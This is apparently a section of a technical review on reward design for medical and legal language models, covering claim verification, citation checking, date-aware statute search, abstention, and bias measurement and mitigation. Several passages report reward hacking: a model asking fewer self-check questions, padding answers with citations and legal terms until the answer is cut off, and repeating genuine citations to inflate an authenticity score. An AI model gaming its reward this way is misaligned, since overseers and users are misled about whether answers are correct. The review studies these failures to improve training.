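A checker that reads an answer before looking at the evidence may be too ready to agree with it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, try to prevent this by hiding the answer. One model plays all three parts:

1. It answers a question from a set of documents.
2. It turns each important number in its answer into a question to which that number is the reply.
3. It answers those questions from the documents alone, without seeing the first answer. It does this several times, and the most common reply counts.

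The reward is 0 if every number matches and −1 otherwise. In one example, the model describes an unusual form of parkinsonism on the island of Guadeloupe and writes that 78% of patients have a disorder in which people act out their dreams. The second step is to ask what percentage of patients have this disorder, and the third is to find the figure again in the research abstracts. The reward trains both the answering and the checking, and nobody has to supply correct answers.

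After training on 4,721 biomedical questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 improved from 57% to 85% on FACTS Grounding, a test of faithfulness to long documents, including medical and legal ones. The researchers reported the saved version of the model with the best average on their benchmarks, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new tests.

Like Chen and colleagues, they found that an all-or-nothing reward beat a proportional one, with an average of 61.3 compared with 55.5 across seven tests, though the two were equal on FACTS Grounding. In another of their comparisons, rewards of −1 and 0 led to an average of 59.1 and rewards of 0 and 1 led to 50.4, even though both pairs rank answers in exactly the same way. The smaller gap between all-or-nothing and proportional rewards could therefore also depend on details of the training.

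During training, the model also wrote fewer and fewer questions about its own answers, which reduced the chances of a mismatch. The researchers largely stopped this decline by requiring at least three questions per answer, but the model could still ask about the three easiest numbers.

Li and colleagues check only numbers, which is a larger gap for medicine. Their method should catch a wrong dose or survival rate, but it would miss a false claim that contains no number, such as "tetracycline is safe in pregnancy". Hiding the answer also doesn't help if the model misreads a document the same way twice.

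### What checking can't settle

Some medical questions have more than one defensible answer. US guidance recommends regular mammograms from the age of 40, while the UK's screening program starts at around 50. Whether the verifier accepts either age may depend on which page its search finds first, and under an all-or-nothing reward, a single conflicting page could eliminate the answer's entire reward. Baichuan's reward treats uncertain claims the same as refuted ones, so it discourages the model from mentioning treatments with mixed evidence. Ideally, the answer would state that experts disagree, and the verifier would look for evidence of that disagreement.

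Claim verifiers also don't detect what an answer leaves out. Chen and colleagues explicitly instruct theirs not to count an omission as an error. An answer about Lyme disease that describes tetracycline accurately but omits the warning about pregnancy would pass every check in this section. Rubrics can require that warning, which is a good reason to combine them with claim verification, as Baichuan did, provided that a high rubric score can't make up for false claims, or accurate claims for a low rubric score.

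Evidence can support a claim without having influenced the advice. Chen, Zhang and Cai point out that their training of MedAgent-R1 can enforce only that the evidence supports the claim. A model could choose a drug from memory and then look for a guideline that supports that choice. A doctor checking the citation would find nothing wrong, even if the search had passed over better evidence for another drug.

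A verifier can be no more accurate than its sources. *G-CARL* (2026), which trains models to explain medical reports to patients, checks claims against drug labels, textbooks and clinical guidelines. These are safer than pages from a general web search, but they still contain mistakes and go out of date. Storing pages and verdicts makes this worse, because the system can keep approving a claim after a guideline change has made it wrong. In law, a verifier using documents written before June 2022 would reward a model for stating the *Casey* standard as current law.

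## Training for law: statutes, precedents and dates

A legal citation can fail in four ways, and a reward needs different information to catch each of them.

| Requirement | Example of a failure | What a reward needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The authority exists | An opinion by Judge Wilgarten | A complete collection of real cases and statutes |
| It says what the answer claims | *Miranda* cited for same-sex marriage | The text and a reliable reader |
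| It applies in the jurisdiction | An Australian ruling in an answer about Texas | The origin of the authority and the place of the dispute |
| It was in force at the relevant date | *Casey* as current law | The date of the events and the history of the authority |

It is easier to check whether a statute was in force on a given date than whether a precedent was. An amendment normally has an effective date, so a program can store each version of an article with the first and last day it applied. The text of a court opinion doesn't change when a later court overrules it, and the later court may reject only part of it. Lawyers therefore use citators, services such as Shepard's and KeyCite that track how later cases have treated an earlier one. Without similar information, a developer would struggle to build a reward that catches the *Casey* error.

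### Training on legal exams

One approach in 2025 was to train models on exam questions with known answers, a method already used in medicine. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on Chinese multiple-choice law questions in *Unilaw-R1*. Most of the questions came from JEC-QA, a public collection of 26,365 questions, and the rest from national judicial exams held between 2015 and 2021.

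The questions came without explanations, so the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 reason through them and kept the responses whose final answer matched the key. They rewrote a tenth of these to follow the usual form of legal argument, from a general rule through the facts to a conclusion. For a tenth of the questions that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, they gave DeepSeek-V3 the right answer and had it write an explanation. This is a little risky, because a model given the answer can write a plausible but legally unsound argument for it. DeepSeek-V3 then scored all the reasoning, which left about 17,000 examples for SFT.

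The RL stage used GRPO on 8,000 questions, with the reward

$$R=0.9\,R_{\text{accuracy}}+0.1\,R_{\text{format}}+0.1\,R_{\text{validity}}$$

Accuracy and format each score 0 or 1. Legal validity scores 0, 1 or 2, depending on how well the reasoning fits the expected answer. A right answer in the correct format therefore gets at least 1.0, and a wrong answer gets at most 0.3. When all the answers in a group are right and correctly formatted, only the validity score separates them, and GRPO magnifies even a small difference.

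A general language model gives the validity score, following instructions about legal argument and citation style. The procedure doesn't include looking up the cited statutes, so an article that has been out of force for years could pass if it fits the expected answer. Most of these exams predate January 2021, when China's Civil Code replaced the country's separate contract, property and marriage laws, so the expected answer may also be out of date.

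On two Chinese legal benchmarks, Unilaw-R1 averaged 6.6 points higher than its base model, which averaged 46.6%. That comparison covers the whole method, so it doesn't isolate what the validity reward contributed.

### Matching the law to the date

Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, give an example of a 2010 Chinese criminal case in which the 2009 and 2023 versions of Article 74 of the Criminal Law lead to opposite conclusions about whether the defendant can get probation. They had law students collect provisions that had changed substantially across 13 amendments between 2000 and 2025, then asked models to recite the text in force in a given year. The models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, close to the end of their training data, and worse on both older and newer ones. Giving them a search tool was not enough, because search agents rarely included a date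 in their queries.

The researchers' own agent, LegalSearch-R1, can search the web for commentary, but it gets statutes from a local collection. This holds every historical version of 16 major Chinese statutes, and each article has a start and end date. A search works as follows:

1. A language model extracts the date, any article numbers and the legal keywords from the query.
2. The system removes every provision that was not in force at that date.
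3. It ranks the remaining provisions by exact keywords, similarity of meaning and word frequency, and combines the three rankings. Exact keywords count most.

The order of these steps matters because the old and new versions of an article often have almost the same wording. A search that ranked them by similarity alone could easily put the wrong one first.

Fan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO to use these tools. Of the 3,584 training questions, 2,104 mention a specific year. An answer scores 1 if it is correct and properly formatted, and 0 otherwise. Training also slightly raises the advantage of tokens the model was unsure about, to help it learn to include dates when planning a search.

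The reward doesn't check the date directly. A model that uses the wrong version of a law usually gets no reward because its answer is wrong, but some wrong answers can still be rewarded. In the recitation task, an answer must score at least 0.95 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the text matches in the same order. If an amendment changed a prison term from three years to five in an article of 200 Chinese characters, only one character would differ, and the old version would score 0.995. The researchers reduced this risk by choosing provisions with larger changes.

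The trained agent outperformed other research agents and specialized legal models by 12.9% to 29.8% across the benchmark, and by 57.7% to 80.3% on consistency with dates. Much of the gain on dates probably comes from the dated collection, because a model that can look up the 2009 text doesn't have to rely on its training for it.

Even perfect filtering by date would give some wrong answers. Chinese criminal law, like that of many countries, generally applies a later law to an earlier act if the later law is more lenient. A search limited to the year of the offense would miss that law, so the defendant could appear to face a longer sentence than a court could impose. The agent would have to search again using the date of the trial.

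### Judging whether the evidence is sufficient

A search can also return nothing that answers the question. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) tried to train reward models that prefer an answer when the retrieved passages support one and abstention when they don't. They started with Legal RAG Bench, an existing dataset of 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, and 4,876 passages from a guide to criminal trials. Each question is paired with one of these passages that answers it.

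1. They built six sets of ten passages for each question. Three sets include the passage with the answer and nine others. The other three leave out that passage and everything else from the same part of the guide.
2. The irrelevant passages come from random selection, keyword search or a search by meaning, so some look much more relevant than others.
3. Four language models answered every question from each set, giving 2,400 responses.
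4. An automatic grader marked whether each response attempted an answer. If it did, the grader also judged whether the passages supported it, whether it agreed with the expert's answer, and whether it was complete.
5. The researchers compared the four responses to each set in pairs. If the passages contained the answer, attempting one beat abstaining, and support, correctness and completeness decided between two attempts, in that order. If they did not, abstaining beat answering, however good the answer was.

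Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 had a winner. In one pair, the question is whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused. The passage says that the court may excuse someone who can't be impartial. The better response says that the judge doesn't have to, while the worse one says there isn't enough information.

The models abstained 95% of the time when given random passages that lacked the answer, but only 74% of the time when a search had chosen passages that looked relevant. Legal research tools work under the second, harder condition because they normally fetch passages that resemble the question.

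### The length problem

In 957 of the 1,220 pairs, one response answered and the other abstained. Abstentions were about 11 tokens long, and answers about 100. The length difference matters because the reward models here are ordinary language models that score a response by its probability. Every added token lowers the total probability, so scoring by the total favors short responses. Averaging per token removes that direct penalty, but a model can still learn to score responses by length.

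The researchers therefore had Ministral, an 8-billion-parameter model, rewrite the short responses at greater length. They then trained models with DPO on different sets of pairs, some of which came from ContextualJudgeBench, a general benchmark with similar comparisons. The table shows how often each model picked the better response in 280 legal pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

| Pairs used in training | Ministral, 8 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 2 billion |
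|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 61.8% |
| General | 67.6% | 66.4% |
| Legal, original | 61.9% | 63.6% |
| General and legal, original | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Legal, rewritten | 81.8% | 81.1% |
| General and legal, rewritten | 84.9% | 81.4% |

Ministral's gain of 25.6 points probably overstates how much it learned about law. The 280 test pairs had gone through the same rewriting as the training pairs. In many of them, Ministral had written one response and a different model the other, so training could also have taught Ministral to recognize the rewritten text.

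The rewriting also changed what many pairs train a model to do. When the passages contained the answer, the losing response had usually been a needless abstention, which Ministral replaced with a confident answer from general knowledge. These pairs usefully train a model to prefer supported answers to unsupported ones, but they no longer train it to avoid abstaining too often.

Results on the general benchmark, whose pairs were not rewritten, are more reassuring. When the evidence was insufficient, the trained Ministral model preferred abstaining in 78% of pairs, up from 30%. When the evidence was sufficient, it preferred answering in 93%, up from 74%. Each of these figures comes from only about 50 pairs, and the training data included other pairs from the same benchmark.

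### From Victoria to the United States

Franzone and colleagues also tested the models on 500 yes-or-no questions about US housing statutes, each with the relevant text. Ministral's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, it almost always preferred "yes", so it got all the "yes" questions right and nearly all the "no" questions wrong. After training, it got 61% of the "yes" questions and 74% of the "no" questions right. The model clearly became better at using the statute, but losing a bias toward "yes" is a simpler improvement than learning to interpret housing law.

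Two Qwen models improved by only 2 to 3 points on the same questions. On 117 US bar exam questions, the gains were between 0 and 4 points, small enough to be due to chance. These tests always supplied a relevant text, so they can't show whether the preference for abstaining also carried over to US law.

All these results measure how well a model chooses between two finished responses. The researchers didn't test whether the trained models write better answers, or use them as the reward in RL. RL would be a harder test, because training could exploit answers that the reward model overrates. No lawyers checked the labels. Three other language models mostly agreed with the grader, and using their labels kept the same winner in 92% of pairs, but models can make the same mistake about a legal rule.

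### A different LegalRewardBench

Franzone and colleagues call their set of pairs LegalRewardBench. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents an unrelated benchmark of the same name, with 1,331 pairs in Chinese. This second benchmark covers five kinds of work, from recalling statutes to drafting indictments, and doesn't focus on abstention. Annotators with legal knowledge wrote rubrics, and programs or a language model used them to score answers from about 30 models. The researchers selected pairs with a clear gap in scores and kept those where a human reviewer agreed on which answer was better.

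The best judge, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the better answer in 86.9% of pairs, while the best dedicated reward model reached 78.3%. Legal training didn't help much either. LegalOne-8B, a legal model, scored 74.7%, slightly below the general model Qwen3-8B at 75.7%. Huang and colleagues also trained reward models on legal preferences, but the gains were limited and inconsistent. The gain was large on the Victorian pairs, where the training and test data were built the same way.

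Reference answers helped more. With one, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 91.8%, and GPT-5.2 rose from 80.5% to 88.7%. They are useful for training on exam questions or decided cases, but a new client's problem has no reference answer. For drafting documents, two of the five models tested did worse with a reference answer, perhaps because a good indictment can differ greatly from the reference.

Length could affect these results too. The better answers were a third longer on average, and almost twice as long in tasks such as predicting a sentence, so favoring long answers would give a judge an advantage.

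### Rewarding answers that look legal

A developer might try to avoid the difficulty of judging legal answers by rewarding things that are easy to count. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, did this deliberately to see what would happen. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 476 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a set of US legal reasoning tasks. The reward was

$$R=1.0\,c+0.7\,l+0.3\,w$$

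where $c$ is the number of citations, $l$ the number of legal terms and $w$ the number of words. Each is measured relative to the untrained model's usual output and capped. Whether the answer is right has no effect on the reward.

The prompt told the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The researchers then tested it on 320 other questions:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
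| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with an answer line | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct when there was an answer line | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |

Accuracy fell mostly because the answer line was missing. Responses could have at most 256 tokens, about 190 words, but the length reward kept rising until about 308 words. The model learned to fill the available space, so the limit cut off the text before it reached an answer.

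Sahoo and Shenk describe this as strategic abstention, but their experiment can't show whether the model learned to avoid answering or only ran out of space. Testing the trained model with a higher length limit would settle this. They also offer a proof that never answering is the best strategy under such a reward. The proof assumes that a response with an answer line can have the same citations, legal terms and length as one without it, but two such responses would earn the same reward. Not answering has an advantage only if responses with answers tend to be shorter or the answer line takes up space that other text could use.

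It is also unclear whether the model kept its ability to reason about law. The 65.7% comes from about 35 answers, and in a smaller test only one of five answers was right.

Checking only the format of the new citations cannot establish whether the cases exist. The researchers extracted 12 case names from the trained model's responses to 84 questions, and all of them passed a test of whether they looked like real case names. *Boxx v. Long* appeared five times. *Bowers v. Hardy* resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. The researchers did not look the names up in a database, so it is unclear how many of the cases exist.

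They propose counting only citations that appear in a case database, placing the answer first, and stopping the length reward before the text reaches its limit. They also propose rewarding correct answers, but a small bonus wouldn't be enough. Late in training, a typical long response scored about 1.0, while "Answer: Yes" alone would have scored −1.1, so a correct short answer would need a bonus of more than about 2 points to match it.

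### Repeating genuine statutes

Checking citations against a database prevents invented ones from earning credit, but a model can still exploit how the reward counts the real ones. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, show this with Chinese statutes. For each citation, a program finds the most similar article in a database. The citation counts as genuine if the name and number match and the quoted words appear in the official text. The reward is

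$$R_{\text{authenticity}}=\frac{\text{genuine citations}}{\text{all citations}}$$

and an answer with no citations gets 0.

Suppose an answer cites two real articles and one invented one. It scores 2/3, or 0.67. If it cites each real article five times, it scores 10/11, or 0.91, even though the invented article is still there. Baichuan described the same padding problem for medical claims, but here the model can raise its score by repeating citations, without adding any new true statements.

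To test whether a model would learn this shortcut during training, the researchers applied GRPO to a Qwen3-8B model that had already gone through SFT. The reward combined authenticity with scores on the legal tasks. One version kept the authenticity reward on throughout, while the other allowed their scheduling method to switch it off.

| | SFT only | Reward always on | Reward scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
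| Authenticity reward | 0.542 | 0.934 | 0.761 |
| Citations per answer | 3.18 | 12.46 | 4.27 |
| Mentions of each correct and relevant statute | 1.21 | 4.87 | 1.48 |
| Citations that fail the check, per answer | about 1.5 | about 0.8 | about 1.0 |
| Score for applying statutes | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.681 |

When the reward was always on, the model quadrupled its citations but hardly improved at applying the law. Rough estimates from the published averages suggest that some of the rise in reward reflected real progress, because fewer citations failed. If the number of failed citations had stayed at 1.5, repetition alone would have raised the reward to only about 0.88.

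### Switching a reward off

Authenticity is one of six auxiliary rewards in the scheduling method. The others concern the format of the output and citations, the style of the language, and whether the cited statutes support the conclusion. Rewards for the main tasks, such as identifying the right charge, are always on.

1. Training uses one auxiliary reward at a time.
2. At regular intervals, the researchers test the model on separate cases and save a copy of it.
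3. If the best test score hasn't risen by a set minimum over the last four intervals, they switch the auxiliary reward off.
4. They return to the copy with the best score, which undoes any damage since then, and switch on the next reward.
5. After the sixth, training continues with only the main rewards until progress stops or the planned training ends.

This limits reward hacking without anyone having to identify the trick, but it depends on the separate test. A fault that doesn't lower the test score, such as quoting the same article twice, could survive. Counting each statute once would be a simpler fix for that fault, although the model might then pad its answers with real but irrelevant statutes. The authenticity formula also doesn't require a statute to have been in force at the date of the case.

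On ChJGBench, a benchmark of 3,462 real Chinese cases, the full method scored 0.779. The main rewards alone scored 0.768, and using all six auxiliary rewards at once scored 0.767, so the extra rewards helped only when they were scheduled. Without returning to earlier copies of the model, the method scored 0.772. These differences are small, and in a separate experiment, changing the order of the six rewards moved the score by up to 0.006.

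SFT accounted for over nine tenths of the total gain, raising the score from 0.641 for the untrained model to 0.767. The training examples came from court documents, with reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. This reasoning is about four times as long as the answer, so ordinary SFT mostly trains the reasoning. Weighting the reasoning and the answer equally raised the score from 0.740 to 0.767, a larger gain than the RL stage then added.

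### Commercial legal tools

Neither of these reward hacking experiments tested a commercial tool, and both made reward hacking unusually likely. Sahoo and Shenk left correctness out of the reward, and Hu and colleagues kept a flawed reward active to see how the model would exploit it. We can't tell from these results how often a vendor's training goes wrong, or whether vendors use such rewards at all. Both experiments also used 8-billion-parameter models, and Sahoo and Shenk did only one training run. A larger model might find less obvious shortcuts, or its developers might notice the problem sooner.

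The incentives they found don't depend on the size of the model. If a reward for the share of genuine citations counts every mention, any model can raise its score by repeating a genuine citation. Any reward for length encourages text that takes room from the answer when space is limited. A vendor can check for both problems by counting how many different authorities each answer cites and how many answers reach a conclusion.

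A legal publisher can already use its case database to check whether a case exists. But Lexis+ AI cited a real case when it gave the overruled *Casey* standard, so rewarding genuine citations would probably do little to improve such a tool. Rewarding answers whose citations support the claim, come from the right jurisdiction and are valid for the relevant date could do more, but the publisher would have to connect its citator to training and have lawyers check that answers are being scored correctly.

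## Unequal answers: measuring and reducing bias

A legal tool could cite the right statute for the right date and still give a man better advice than a woman. Checking each answer separately might miss this bias, so researchers use a counterfactual test, in which they keep a case fixed, change only the person's race, sex, income or dialect, and compare the answers.

### Measuring the gap

Many hospitals score emergency patients from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). Suppose a model scores $n$ cases, and $s_i(a)$ is its score for case $i$ when the patient belongs to group $a$. The average gap between groups $a$ and $b$ is

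$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[s_i(a)-s_i(b)\big]$$

Researchers also report the flip rate, the share of cases in which the two scores differ at all. Here are five invented cases:

| Case | Woman | Man | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Severe headache | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Back pain | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Broken wrist | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Asthma attack | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The average gap is +0.2, so the model rates women as slightly less urgent on average. The flip rate is 60%. If the two headache scores were equal, the average gap would be zero, but the woman with chest pain would still wait longer than the man.

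A model may also change its answer when the case has not changed, because it chooses words partly at random. Researchers can measure this by running the same prompt repeatedly. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites work by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which six models changed their clinical decisions in 2.5% to 23.7% of such repeats. A flip rate of 10% would therefore suggest bias in some models but could be random variation in others.

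The result also depends on how researchers signal the group. A label such as "Black woman" may make a model answer carefully, while a name or a dialect may not. The same paper describes a study of 14.8 million prompts in which Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues for the same group led to different conclusions about the size and even the direction of the bias.

### When answers should differ

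Answers should sometimes differ depending on the person. A 30-year-old woman with abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test, which a man doesn't need. A low-income tenant should hear about free legal aid, which a rich tenant probably wouldn't qualify for.

It helps to ask whether a detail such as income, race or dialect still changes the right advice once the rest of the case is known. Income can affect which drug a patient can afford, but not whether a head injury needs a scan. Ancestry affects how likely sickle cell disease is before a test, but after the diagnosis, race is no reason to treat the pain differently. Dialect may call for different wording, but the advice should stay the same.

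People disagree about when two versions of a medical question should get different answers. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) asked raters whether the ideal answers to such pairs should differ. Health equity experts said yes more often than physicians did.

### Evidence from medicine

The study by Omar and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, is the largest test of this kind in emergency care. It used 1,000 cases, half real and half invented. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), a summary from the researchers' own institution, the nine models tested produced more than 1.7 million recommendations and more often advised low-income patients to have no further tests. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models more often sent Black and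 homeless patients to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. Bias can therefore mean too much treatment as well as too little. The patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after statistical correction.

The sixfold difference in recommendations for mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients doesn't show how many people it affects. A rise from 1% to 6% would mean five more patients in 100 get the recommendation, while a rise from 10% to 60% would mean 50 more do.

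*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five newer models on 9,346 pairs of cases based on emergency visits in Boston. The cases in each pair differed only in the patient's sex and first name. The share of pairs that got different answers ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1 Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron 3 Super. Gemini 3 Flash changed its answer on 11.7% of pairs but on only 0.4% of exact repeats, so chance can't explain its result.

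A model can have a high flip rate without treating one sex worse overall. Nemotron's flips went in both directions almost equally often, but DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman as less urgent about 2.15 times as often as the man. Yet DeepSeek-V3.1's scores predicted hospital admission about equally well for women and men, so a hospital that checked only this common standard of fairness would have missed the problem.

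The same two researchers got a very different result for pain treatment. They gave 17 models six cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians, varying the patient's sex and using four races in each case. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across all the models. A few did when the correction was applied within a single model, and those favored Black patients. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's race or sex. The same White male patient got the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses from one combination of model and settings and in 93% from another.

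The two results don't necessarily conflict. Thousands of pairs can reveal a small effect that 56 cases would not. In the first part of the pain study, the researchers couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. A model may also have learned to treat patients equally in pain cases but not in cases of chest pain or psychiatric symptoms. Both studies relied heavily on small or older models, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models available in 2026.

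Most people get their advice as text, which is harder to compare than scores or doses. Pfohl and colleagues created EquityMedQA, a set of 4,619 medical questions designed to bring out biased answers, and had people rate Med-PaLM 2's responses for six kinds of bias, such as stereotypes or a failure to correct a prejudiced assumption in the question. Health equity experts found bias in 12.6% of the answers, compared with 3.0% for ordinary health questions. When raters compared answers to pairs of questions written by people, health equity experts found bias in 18.3% of the pairs and physicians in 12.7%. Because Med-PaLM 2 dates from 2023, the questions are now more useful than these rates.

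### Evidence from law

Law has far fewer such tests. The Czech parenting study by Harašta and colleagues, which found a gap between Adam and Eve, is a clear example, but it was small and preliminary. Young and Matthews also describe Salinas, Haim and Nyarko's audit of general advice, in which names associated with women and racial minorities led to worse advice, and names associated with Black women led to the worst.

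*LLMs on Trial* (2025) examines judicial fairness. For sentencing, a counterfactual test is a better check for bias than comparing a model's decisions with those of real courts. If judges have given one group longer sentences for the same crime, a model that predicts their decisions perfectly will repeat the bias and still be scored as perfectly accurate.

### Hiding the detail

The easiest remedy is to remove the patient's name, sex and age before the model reads the case. When Young and Matthews removed these details, Gemini 3 Flash's flip rate fell to 0.5%, and its agreement with the human triage scores fell by about 2%. The lower flip rate was almost guaranteed, since the two versions of each case had become nearly identical. The small loss of agreement is more informative, but the study excluded obstetric cases, in which a patient's sex matters most.

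Step-by-step reasoning reduced agreement with the human scores in all five models and raised the flip rate in four.

Hiding details is also hard in conversation, where every message may reveal a user's sex, income or dialect, so a model used by the public has to learn which details to ignore.

### Balancing the training data

One way to reduce bias is to add a copy of each training case with the person's group swapped and the answer unchanged. This works only if someone first removes the cases in which the answer should change. Another way is to show the model more cases from groups that are rare in the data.

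Generating the missing cases with a language model is risky because training on them could make the imbalance worse. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found that Baichuan's model was more likely than two other Chinese models to underrepresent ethnic minorities in cases it wrote for medical students.

Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *EQPO*, tested both resampling, which repeats cases from rare groups, and a change to GRPO itself. Their models diagnose diseases from images such as X-rays and photographs of skin. In ordinary GRPO, a group with more cases has more influence on training. EQPO divides the advantage of each answer by

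$$T=\sqrt{N}\;\bar r$$

where $N$ is the number of cases from the patient's group and $\bar r$ is the group's average reward. A similar factor corrects for the type of image. Rare groups, and groups on which the model does badly, therefore count for more. If one group has 100 times as many cases as another and their average rewards are equal, the smaller group's share of the training signal rises from about 1% to 9%.

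The table uses F1, a score that is high only if a model finds most cases of a disease and raises few false alarms. Both gaps are differences between patient groups defined by age and sex. The second-to-last column concerns how often a positive diagnosis is right.

| Model and training | Gap in F1 | Gap in correct positive diagnoses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| QoQ-Med3, GRPO | 9.2 | 16.6 | 76.6% |
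| QoQ-Med3, GRPO with resampling | 8.7 | 32.2 | 77.5% |
| QoQ-Med3, EQPO | 5.3 | 22.7 | 78.7% |
| MedGemma, GRPO | 8.0 | 22.4 | 80.0% |
| MedGemma, GRPO with resampling | 8.4 | 23.8 | 80.8% |
| MedGemma, EQPO | 7.2 | 11.7 | 81.8% |

Resampling hardly changed the gap in F1, and it lowered the average F1 by 2 to 3 points in both models. EQPO did better without lowering accuracy, but its success depended on the model and the measure. In QoQ-Med3, the gap in F1 fell by 43%, but the gap in correct positive diagnoses grew. In MedGemma, the gap in F1 fell by only 9%, while the gap in correct positive diagnoses halved.

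Many medical records don't include a patient's group, so the researchers also had the method infer groups from the pattern of rewards. This narrowed the F1 gap in QoQ-Med3 to 7.2 but widened it in MedGemma to 10.7.

EQPO also can't help with a case that the model gets wrong every time, because dividing an advantage of zero by a smaller number still gives zero. The experiment measured the models' accuracy for each group, not whether two otherwise identical patients got the same answer.

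### Preferring consistent answers

Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, worked on consistency directly, using preference pairs:

1. A teacher model, Google's Gemini, answers a medical question that doesn't mention the patient's race or sex.
2. A program picks these details at random, and the teacher adds them to the question.
3. The model in training answers the new question twice.
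4. The answer closer in meaning to the teacher's becomes the preferred one.
5. The model trains on the pairs with a simpler relative of DPO.

Training on about 1,500 questions from EquityMedQA was enough to reduce gaps between groups in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Before this training, one medical model, OpenBioLLM, showed differences of more than 15 percentage points between groups on six of ten questions about whether a patient needed a scan. The largest difference was 35 points. After training, the differences shrank in all four models for both scans and specialist referrals. Another medical model, Meditron, no longer showed significant differences in decisions about pain treatment.

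Gaps also fell on a third task, in which models judged statements such as the claim that a patient was exaggerating pain. This is encouraging because the training questions did not come from any of the three tasks. Accuracy on 500 questions about biomedical research did not fall much. But the tests varied only race and sex, so it is unclear whether a model trained this way would also treat rich and poor patients alike.

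The method rewards the model for matching an answer written without a particular person in mind. If the teacher's answer about a heart attack describes only the symptoms most common in men, the model learns to give women the same incomplete answer. The researchers say that developers must check for questions where a difference is justified, but their tests used only cases where race and sex shouldn't matter, so a model that had stopped suggesting pregnancy tests would have scored just as well.

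### Penalizing gaps during RL

Few studies have tested RL as a way to reduce bias in medicine, and almost none have done so for legal advice. The most relevant new work concerns general requests. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary RL improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups.

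GRPO can allow this because it never compares answers for a man with answers for a woman. The reward model can worsen the bias. In this study, it scored the same answer higher when the prompt described a White or male person.

Demir and colleagues built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or sex and labelled each pair by whether the difference should matter. Where it shouldn't, one version of their method adds the penalty

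$$\tfrac12(\mu_a-\mu_b)^2$$

where $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the average rewards for the two prompts. Suppose answers about chest pain score 0.8 on average for a man and 0.6 for a woman. The penalty is 0.02, and training can reduce it by improving her answers or by making his worse. Only the ordinary reward for quality, which stays in place, favors improving hers.

Part of that gap may come from the reward model, so a second version scores both sets of answers under the same prompt. A program rewrites the man's answers to refer to a woman, changing words such as "he" and "his". If the rewritten answers score 0.7 under the woman's prompt and her own answers score 0.6, only half of the original 0.2 gap came from the answers. The method makes the same comparison under the man's prompt and penalizes the gap that remains.

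The researchers report that the gaps shrank with no loss of overall quality, and that the models still adapted when race or sex was relevant. For medicine, the main weakness is that two answers can earn the same reward but give different advice. A clear, polite reply that recommends rest might score as well as one that recommends an ambulance. A medical version would need to compare the recommendations as well as the scores.

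Rewarding unbiased language alone may also produce replies that avoid bias but leave a patient without an answer. In *BiasGRPO* (2026), GRPO did better than DPO and proximal policy optimisation on general tests of bias and toxicity. In one example, though, the trained model avoided a prejudiced premise by changing the subject to an anecdote about a friend.

### Bias among the experts

Preference pairs, rubrics and reward models depend on someone's idea of a good answer, and experts can be biased too. The pain study cites work by Hoffman and colleagues in which half of a sample of White medical students and residents believed false claims about biological differences between Black and White people. Participants who believed these claims rated a Black patient's pain lower. If they wrote training examples, SFT would teach a model to imitate their mistakes.

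Experts may miss bias in a model's answers. When Med-PaLM 2 repeated a myth about differences in skin thickness between Black and White patients, only one of five physicians and one of five health equity experts marked the answer as biased. Most raters also accepted answers that recommended older, race-adjusted formulas for kidney function over newer ones without the adjustment.

A majority vote would have approved the answer about skin. If each of three raters has a 20% chance of noticing a real bias, at least one will notice it 49% of the time, but a majority will do so only 10% of the time. Rejecting every flagged answer would also reject some good ones. If each rater wrongly flags 5% of unbiased answers, about 14% of those answers will get at least one flag. A second review of answers with a single flag would catch more bias than a majority vote and reject fewer good answers than acting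 on every flag.

Some disagreements also occur between groups of raters. On a mixed set of questions, physicians found bias in 7.8% of Med-PaLM 2's answers, and health equity experts found it in 22.0%. Members of the public reported more bias than either group. Among them, younger raters reported more than older raters, and Black raters reported more than White raters. The raters who saw more bias were not necessarily right. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the public may have flagged some answers out of caution because they lacked the expertise to judge them.

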